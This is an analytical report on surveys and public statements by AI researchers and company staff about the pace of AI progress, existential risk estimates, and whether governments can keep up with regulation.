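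Most researchers perceived an acceleration, as most had in earlier surveys. The share who chose the second half as the faster one was 67 percent in 2016 and 56 percent in 2022. Even after the excitement of 2023, a smaller share reported an acceleration than in 2016. These researchers know the work at first hand, so their answers are more valuable than general impressions of the news. But the answers describe individual areas, and a specialist in robot grasping might have had a slow few years while language models improved rapidly.

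Another question asked roughly 300 respondents how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, their improvements would speed up further improvements, and within five years technology might advance more than ten times as fast as before. The median respondent gave it about an even chance, as in 2016 and 2022. If progress did become ten times faster, technology would change as much in the two years it might take to pass a bill as it previously would have in twenty.

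However, researchers did not expect such a jump to follow quickly. They gave a median chance of 20 percent that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming humans at every task, and 80 percent that it would within thirty years, which might be enough time for legislators to respond.

Regulators also have to understand the AI systems they regulate, and respondents expected this to remain difficult. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of a typical leading AI system in 2028 would be able to know its true reasons for a particular choice. Sixty-one percent considered this unlikely or very unlikely, and only 20 percent gave it better than even odds. A court deciding whether a bank's AI system rejected an applicant because of race would face the same difficulty, even if it heard the case quickly.

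### Surveys since 2023

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the survey provided community feedback to a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked on the project from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, so some results come from far fewer than 475 people. For example, only about 55 percent answered the questions on AI reasoning.

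The answers most relevant to regulation concern evaluation, meaning tests of how well and how safely AI systems work. Three quarters of respondents agreed that a lack of rigor in evaluation was holding back AI research, and 8 percent disagreed. Asked to name the biggest obstacle to evaluating AI systems, 40 percent chose a lack of suitable methods, 26 percent the difficulty of seeing how the systems work inside, and 18 percent the cost and time involved. These answers suggest a problem that faster lawmaking would not solve, because a legislature could quickly require safety tests that nobody knew how to carry out properly.

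The panel saw signs of concern in these answers that organizations were deploying AI without suitable checks. The evidence for this is thin, since most respondents apparently expected organizations to be cautious. Fifty-eight percent agreed that organizations would be reluctant to deploy AI systems without more convincing evaluation methods, and only about 17 percent disagreed.

The panel itself wrote, in its chapter on ethics and safety, that AI's rapid advance had made the risks more urgent and that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms to address them". AAAI presents the report's findings as the opinions of the panel members, whom its president had selected, so it would be wrong to attribute the statement to 475 researchers.

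In *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher highlights two more results from the survey. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, and 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing such intelligence directly. The first result does not necessarily mean that governments have plenty of time, because respondents were judging only one route to general intelligence and some may have expected a better one to appear soon. They also answered before March 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. The second result concerns researchers' own priorities, which respondents could hold whatever speed of AI development they preferred.

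Other recent surveys have worded the question about speed differently. In one, four in ten researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent said it should (Tech Brew, 2025). Sandle (2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Support for slower AI may have risen sharply since 2023, but comparing that last result with the 34.7 percent from 2023 can't show it. ESPAI's question was about global AI progress as a whole, whereas the 2026 result concerns only the most capable systems. A researcher who wants rapid progress in medical imaging and a halt to the largest general-purpose models could have chosen "somewhat faster" in 2023 and joined the majority in 2026. ESPAI also offered no option to stop, and its respondents chose the speed that would make them most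 optimistic, which is a weaker statement than saying what they favor doing.

Even if surveys in different years used identical wording, their results would be hard to compare, because the current speed of AI changes. A researcher who thought the pace of 2023 was exactly right would have chosen "current speed" that year. If AI now advances faster, the same researcher would ask for a slowdown today without having changed their mind. To separate a change of opinion from a change in AI, a survey team would need to ask similar people about a fixed pace, such as the one they remember from a particular year.

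### Slower progress and slow governments

Researchers who want slower AI progress can even have some confidence in governments. Competing companies are unlikely to slow down together on their own, so legislators or regulators would probably have to set limits and check that companies obeyed them. A researcher who thinks governments can't do this may see little point in supporting a slowdown and put more hope in safety research. ESPAI's question does not show this connection, because respondents could wish for slower progress without considering who would bring it about.

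In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies stated that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

People who want AI regulated can still be optimistic about it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab survey of 216 computer science professors, apparently the same poll that Axios reported with a slightly different number of respondents. Seventy-two percent were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and only 17 percent were pessimistic. Axios reported that nearly four in five wanted some public body to regulate AI. If both sets of figures come from the same people, most of the professors must have been optimists who wanted regulation.

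ESPAI also doesn't show how many of the researchers who wanted faster progress expected regulators to fall behind. AI Impacts could find out by adding CFR's question about 2035 to its next survey. If researchers who want slower progress and those who want faster progress gave similar forecasts for governments, researchers' forecasts couldn't be inferred from the speed they prefer.

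## Why do surveys of AI researchers paint such different pictures of their worries?

Half of the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5 percent or more. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3 percent mentioned existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that ends humanity or does irreversible harm. The first result led to headlines about AI wiping out humanity, and the London team has presented its own as a correction. The same researchers could give both answers, because someone can think a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and still worry more about something else. Neither result shows whether researchers think governments are too slow.

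### A probability and a greatest worry

ESPAI asked respondents how likely further progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A random part of the sample got this wording, and the rest got one of two variants. Grace and colleagues report similar answers to all three.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
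|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median for the second version looks odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could lead to extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But 51 percent is close enough to 47 percent for chance to explain the difference, and the median probably doubled because people tend to answer in round numbers. The time limit lowered the estimates slightly, as it should.

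Nearly everyone also answered a question in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was again 5 percent. Sixty-eight percent of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

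The London team of O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) thought that asking for predictions hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they instead asked people to answer in their own words, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). About 126 people, or 3.4 percent, named existential risk.

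A researcher might think AI has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity at some unknown date, and be almost certain that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election. They would enter "5" for the chance of extinction in ESPAI and write "fake news" as their main worry in the London survey. Even if all 3,718 London answers came from people who would give extinction a 5 percent chance, the share naming it as their main worry could still be 3 percent.

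Like the other survey's respondents, ESPAI's seem to have been more concerned about misinformation than about the end of humanity. About half of them rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Of this group, 86 percent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other development. When Grace and colleagues ranked the developments by how many people chose "extreme concern", a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh.

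The London survey also shows that the form of a question affects the answers. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77 percent ticked misinformation and fake news, according to Tech Brew. Only 8.8 percent mentioned misinformation when they had to name one worry in their own words. A low figure for existential risk in the open question therefore doesn't show that few researchers take it seriously.

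### What does 5 percent mean?

It may still seem strange to worry more about fake news than about a 5 percent chance of extinction, since a 5 percent chance that everyone alive today will die works out to an average of about 400 million deaths. Some researchers may worry less because they expect any catastrophe to be generations away, and two of the three versions of the question set no date. Others may have been thinking of something less than extinction, since the question also covered severe disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, lead researcher Katja Grace concedes that literal extinction may make up only a small part of what respondents were imagining. Headlines about a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the results.

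Many respondents may also not have thought hard about the number they gave. Those who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning they had at most discussed the subject a few times, had the same median, 5 percent, as the whole sample. AI Impacts reasonably cites this as evidence that people with a special interest in AI risk did not inflate the result. A 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little of the central ideas in AI safety.

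People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI's respondents wrote 5 percent when they meant something tiny, because 0 or 1 percent would have been more natural. Many also gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to read as "almost never". ESPAI's median is good evidence that most researchers don't dismiss the danger, but it doesn't reliably measure how large the danger is.

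### What the London categories contain

The 3 percent figure also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The team settled on 51 categories after one researcher tried a longer list on a tenth of the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how often a second person, working independently, would have put an answer in the same category.

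Each answer could go into up to three categories, and the published percentages add up to about 137. The 3.4 percent are therefore people whose answers touched on existential risk, sometimes along with other worries, and who did not necessarily rank it first.

The team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0 percent. This category covers worries about whether AI systems will act in line with human values and stay under human control, which is close to the fear described in ESPAI's second version. Between 4.0 and 7.4 percent of respondents mentioned at least one of the two categories, depending on how many mentioned both. Three smaller categories could also belong with them: superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0 percent). Together, the five could cover up to 12 percent of respondents,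 more than malicious use, the largest single category.

But grouping related answers also raises the totals for other concerns. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Worries about what people do with AI are still much more common than worries about what AI might do by itself, so the London team's main conclusion holds even if its 3 percent figure is too low.

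Respondents' worries varied with their views about the future of AI. Half of the London respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and about 5 percent of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, although the individuals who wrote about catastrophe may not have been the ones who wanted speed.

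### Objections to ESPAI

Researchers criticized ESPAI's extinction question as soon as the 2023 results appeared. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several of their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them reflected the perspective of people who expect disaster, and that some required respondents to assume machines will eventually outperform humans at everything. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

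The assumption does not explain the result. It appeared only in the question about long-run outcomes, and the three versions of the extinction question produced the same or higher medians. Dietterich's complaint about perspective is harder to test, because asking about extinction may make it seem more plausible however the survey team words the question. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. That shows the questionnaire was broader than critics suggested, but a full test would compare people who had seen an extinction question with people who had not.

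Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He said it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. The version of the question about losing control does name a cause, though a very general one. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Grace and colleagues largely accept this. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and say the respondents' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

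O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that ESPAI treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals very little about how much they disagree or how unsure they are. The second criticism is too harsh. Grace and colleagues found that 64 percent of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and they published the spread of answers as well as the medians. AI Impacts answers the first criticism by arguing that even unreliable guesses are useful, because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

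Funding is another source of suspicion. Some of AI Impacts' money comes from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and now regards AI as a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts says that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money went to payments to respondents, which were meant to reduce bias. A sponsor's interests are more likely to affect which questions a team asks than how it counts the answers. This also applies to the London team, whose members work in a department that studies science and society and whose paper criticizes AI safety research for prioritizing speculative risks over immediate ones. Each team asked a legitimate question that suited its interests.

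### The people who did not answer

The London survey covered a wider group than ESPAI, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool. The London team found authors through papers in four AI-related fields submitted to an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment. ESPAI invited people who had published at six leading venues and offered them $50. Most of the researchers invited to either survey never replied.

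| Stage | London survey | Share of invited | ESPAI 2023 | Share of invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened or started | 7,595 | 7.6% | 3,270 | 17.7% |
| Finished | 5,318 | 5.3% | 2,650 | 14.4% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% | 2,778 | 15.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analyzed responses from only 4.3 percent of those they invited. Of the people who started, 30 percent did not finish, and the team excluded another 1,058 who did, apparently because they had not clicked "yes" on the consent form. ESPAI's total in the last row is larger than the one above it because Grace and colleagues kept partly completed questionnaires. ESPAI's figure of 18,459 excludes email addresses that failed, but O'Donovan and colleagues don't say how many of their emails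 never arrived, so the London rates may be somewhat too low.

AI Impacts has criticized the London survey for its response rate of 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for its own survey. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the first figure counts analyzed questionnaires and the second counts anyone who answered a question. Counting only people who finished, the rates are 5 percent for the London survey and 14 percent for AI Impacts, which is still a large gap. AI Impacts also objected that the London team had not been open about how it chose whom to invite, but the 2026 paper describes this in some detail.

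A simple formula shows how far non-response bias could shift a result. Let r be the share of invited people who answered, p the share of respondents who hold some view, and q the share of non-respondents who hold it. The share of everyone invited who hold the view is r × p + (1 − r) × q. In the London survey, 3,718 people answered the open question, so r is about 3.7 percent, and p is 3.4 percent for existential risk. Since nobody knows q, the table below shows the result for several possible values.

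| Non-respondents who would mention existential risk | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 7% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 9.8% |

The overall share would be almost the same as the share among non-respondents, because they make up 96 percent of the total. The usual margin of error, 0.6 percentage points for 3.4 percent of 3,718 people, does not account for how non-respondents might differ. The exact figure of 3 percent therefore deserves little confidence, but the claim that only a minority would name existential risk first deserves much more. For the share to reach even 20 percent, non-respondents would have to mention it six times as often as respondents did.

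O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to answer, but they report no comparison between respondents and non-respondents. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups for ESPAI, using public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to respond. That fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored the invitation and told Scientific American that the survey would attract more junior people. But seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome, so the shortage of senior researchers probably didn't change the median much.

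Dietterich's refusal points to a more serious problem, because it was based on his opinion of the subject. People who think extinction from AI is nonsense may decline a survey that asks about it. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything. AI Impacts notes that these people could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Very few people left once they had begun to answer. In the next wave, in 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined why they had done so. Only twelve replied, and two of them gave reasons that included objections to the likely effects of such research. From this, AI Impacts estimates very roughly that such objections might explain 10 percent of refusals.

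The same formula gives the effect of refusals on that scale. On the question about long-run outcomes, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Suppose a tenth of non-respondents declined because they reject the idea, and would all have answered below 5 percent, while the rest resemble the respondents. Then about 53 percent of everyone invited would give the outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and the median would still be 5 percent. The median would fall below 5 percent only if fewer than 49 percent of non-respondents gave the outcome that much of a chance. That is possible, since non-respondents would have to differ from respondents by only about ten points, but AI Impacts' finding about people who had hardly considered the subject makes it less likely.

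AI Impacts has published results from the 2024 wave as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title adds "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that these researchers were no less worried than those surveyed in 2023.

### What researchers think of government

Neither survey supports the claim that AI researchers think government is too slow. The closest category in the London survey is "regulation", at 4.0 percent, or about 149 people. It combines complaints about too little regulation, too much regulation, and regulation that is bad in some other way. O'Donovan and colleagues have not published separate counts for these complaints. The answer they print as an example criticizes "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions", and someone with that worry might want legislators to take more time. Another 1.6 percent of answers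 expressed worry about the speed of AI development, and 1.0 percent expressed worry that progress might stall.

The 96 percent of researchers who did not name regulation as their greatest worry may still be dissatisfied with governments. Almost all London respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and two thirds wanted the people who create AI systems to be held responsible for their effects. If the London team had asked whether regulators were keeping up with AI, a large majority might have said no, just as 77 percent ticked misinformation when they saw it on a list.

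ESPAI's 5 percent is also poor evidence of what researchers think about government. A researcher who fears extinction may want laws quickly, or may think that no law would help. Another who considers the risk negligible may still be angry that courts have taken years to settle who can use whose data. The majority Sandle reported in favor of slowing or stopping frontier AI has the same limitation.

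Non-response could skew the results even if a survey asked directly about government. Suppose a survey had the same 4.3 percent participation as the London team's, and 60 percent of respondents called the government too slow. If 45 percent of the researchers who did not answer agreed, the true figure would be about 46 percent, which is less than a majority.

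## Are people inside AI companies more worried than other experts?

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier AI companies, so the typical employee's views are unknown. In one set of interviews, company researchers took very fast AI progress more seriously than academics did. In a larger forecasting panel, though, industry experts expected much the same future as economists and policy researchers. Most of the remaining evidence comes from public appeals by employees and executives, who know more than outsiders about unreleased systems but also have more money at stake.

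### Surveys that include company employees

AIWI, a nonprofit that seeks better protection for AI employees, has opened an anonymous questionnaire to anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them and how their companies respond. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the results will cover only people who chose to take part, probably including many with a complaint. Respondents also don't have to name their company.

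Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82 percent of "AI workers" surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt risky. Seventy-two percent said they would support a pause in AI capabilities. "AI workers" could include people at thousands of firms that only use or sell AI, so these figures are weak evidence about the few companies that build the most capable systems.

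*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), an older survey, does report how many people were invited. Of 92 leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied. That 55 percent response rate is far higher than those of the large researcher surveys. But the survey asked what AI companies should do, not whether governments could keep up with them, and only some of those surveyed were company staff.

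*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also combined company engineers with academics and safety researchers. Its author emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent replied. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety. If company staff discuss those ideas more often than academics do, they might be more worried even without having seen any secret systems. People who are already worried may also read more about safety.

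### Interviews with 25 researchers

The most detailed comparison of company researchers and academics is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The team interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven were research scientists at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine worked in academia, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

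The interviews were about AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. Such a system might design a better successor, which then designs a better one, until progress no longer depends on people. Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eleven participants had worked at a frontier company, so at least nine of those twenty had never worked at one.

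In 17 of the interviews, participants raised what the team calls "adaptation lag", the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. They described regulation and institutions trailing behind the technology, which is very close to the claim that AI will outpace governments. At least six of the 17 were outsiders. But the category also covers the limits of human understanding, so it's unclear how many were thinking mainly of governments. Field alone sorted the transcripts into themes, and someone else might have counted differently.

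Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI automating its own development through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Most of the participants who had little concern about the risk were academics. All the company researchers said that they regularly discussed these scenarios at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

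Participants explained this divide in different ways. A former company researcher thought that people inside the companies had watched progress firsthand and seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong. More skeptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave academia for the companies, which would make the two groups disagree even if working at a company never changed anyone's mind.

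The sample can't show which explanation is right. Of the 182 people the team invited, only 25 took part. The team found participants through papers on self-improving AI, conference workshops, recommendations and professional contacts, so even the academics had probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. Krueger, one of the three authors, has called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The team makes no claim about what AI researchers in general believe. Field (2026) is less cautious, writing in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. The sample included seven current employees, which is too few to support that claim.

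The divide may also have narrowed since 2025. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, attributes academics' caution to earlier periods when the field promised too much and lost its reputation. It says academics are still a bit more cautious than people in industry, but AI can already do so much that there is less need to speculate. Few researchers will now name a task they are sure AI won't manage soon.

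### What the researchers wanted from governments

Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the actual danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Several participants doubted anyone could verify compliance. A limit set too early could also block useful work, and one set too late would be useless.

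Almost all participants favored more transparency, such as a duty to report progress in automating AI research. Many expected that progress to be hard to see from outside. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only four expected companies to release them to the public. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for participants who expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. If companies do keep such models internal, a regulator that learns about AI from public releases would be further behind than it realized.

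But some participants expected governments to act forcefully. In seven interviews, people suggested that officials might prevent companies from keeping such systems to themselves. One researcher at a frontier company predicted that the US government would intervene and "the FBI would raid them".

### Industry forecasters in LEAP

LEAP, the forecasting panel mentioned earlier, covers more people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, recruited 76 industry experts, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It compared the groups' forecasts in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly implied faster AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8 percent, showed a statistically significant difference.

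At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 20 of 408 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the groups held identical views. The institute concluded that the groups largely predict similar futures and found no support for the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than other experts.

That conclusion applies to industry as a whole more than to frontier companies. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is best known for making chips. If those 20 expected much faster progress than the other 56, the overall figure could hide the difference. The forecasts also date from 2025. They cover what AI will do, and two experts with the same forecast might not be equally worried about it.

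Heads of frontier companies did expect faster progress than the panel. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The average LEAP expert gave a 23 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by 2030. Judging company insiders by their chief executives will therefore probably exaggerate how much the rest of the industry differs from other experts.

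### The AI safety community

People invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and thinkers who work on threats to humanity's survival, gave much higher estimates of danger in a February 2026 survey. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. ESPAI's median was 5 percent, although its question counted only disasters caused by AI.

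These figures represent only that community. People rarely build a career around preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely, and the organizers warned that the sample probably leans toward people who had already decided the risk was serious. One critic added that the summit had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them essays promoting some of those ideas. The organizers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Some respondents may work for AI companies, but we can't infer from this survey what AI company staff in general think.

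Respondents did value work with governments highly. When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, they favored advocacy, policy and governance, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical research on AI safety. They may think governments are far behind, or that governments will respond to a well-made case.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest public expression of concern by company staff is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement with 1,171 signatures. Its signers write that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that AI capabilities will then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argue that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

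The signers want the US to support an international effort to build the missing tools for everyone to slow down together. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that they are not asking anyone to slow down now, so an employee who thinks AI is moving at the right speed could sign without contradiction.

The statement is good evidence that some leaders of these companies are concerned, since the signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. But it is poor evidence of how common the concern is, because it counts only people who agree. A pollster chooses whom to ask and also counts those who disagree. If 500 of a company's 2,000 employees signed, the other 1,500 might think the statement is wrong or too weak, or might never have read it.

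Signers also have to accept a fixed text, but some added personal comments, which differ considerably. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the world to coordinate to slow down the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously that coordination may be needed, and wanted companies to start designing it before the government gets involved. Stephanie Chan of Google came closest to saying that AI will outpace governments, writing that it may progress "far more quickly than societies and states can adapt". The 1,171 signatures don't show how many signers agree with her.

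The number of signatures varied widely by company. The totals below come from a July 28 copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, when it had 1,134 names.

| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Three quarters of the signers worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, and according to Stan, both companies officially endorsed the statement. Their employees could therefore sign without defying their employer, and some may have felt expected to. Almost a quarter of all signers stayed anonymous on the public list, and some signers were recruiters or sales staff rather than researchers. We can't calculate the share of each company that signed from the table, because it doesn't include how many people at each company could have signed. Using Google's total workforce would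 be misleading, since most of its employees do not work on frontier AI.

### Warnings from company leaders

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed similar views before the statement. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, both favored slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

The warnings became much sharper in September. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed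 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

Hubinger's estimate is less unusual than the headlines suggested. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave human extinction at least a 10 percent chance. Almost half of the researchers who answered ESPAI's main extinction question in 2023 did the same. Hubinger's estimate stands out mainly because it covers only ten years.

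Other insiders were less certain. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wondered for the first time whether things were moving too fast and admitted being unsure.

On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development and proposed a plan for regulation. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX quickly agreed, but the US government did not. Four days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and President Trump rejected a slowdown after the essay appeared. Polls showed that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The administration's refusal was a choice about priorities, so it is little evidence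 of whether government can act quickly.

### Are the warnings self-serving?

Critics doubt that the companies racing to build AI should decide how fast it develops. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

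Others see the warnings as a tactic. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) calls them misdirection because chief executives talk as if they were witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argues that slowing the development of the most advanced AI would protect the leading companies from new competitors. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new major carrier.

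There is also some evidence that companies oppose rules in practice. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies often pay lobbyists to work against the positions they take in public. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states as an example. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. But this does not address Bores's complaint, because a company can withdraw a voluntary policy.

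Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers use calmer words with the press than in private. A resignation that accuses two companies of recklessness is also an odd way to advertise them. The motives behind a warning don't determine whether it is true. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, but mainly disputes who should be in charge of the response.

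Self-interest could distort what insiders say in either direction. A company that needs investors benefits when people expect rapid progress, so its staff's forecasts may be too bold. Employees who fear losing shares or future jobs may keep their worries private, so public statements may understate how worried they are. The London survey of AI researchers shows a small bias on matters that directly affect the business. Tech Brew reports that 25 percent of respondents in industry wanted companies to be free to train AI on any public data, compared with 20 percent of the British public, while academics sided with the public.

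Insiders have better information about AI itself. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which some of its staff must have known before anyone else. But insiders can misjudge even what they experience directly. Anthropic researchers estimated that an AI model had made them about four times as productive, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that figure is probably too high.

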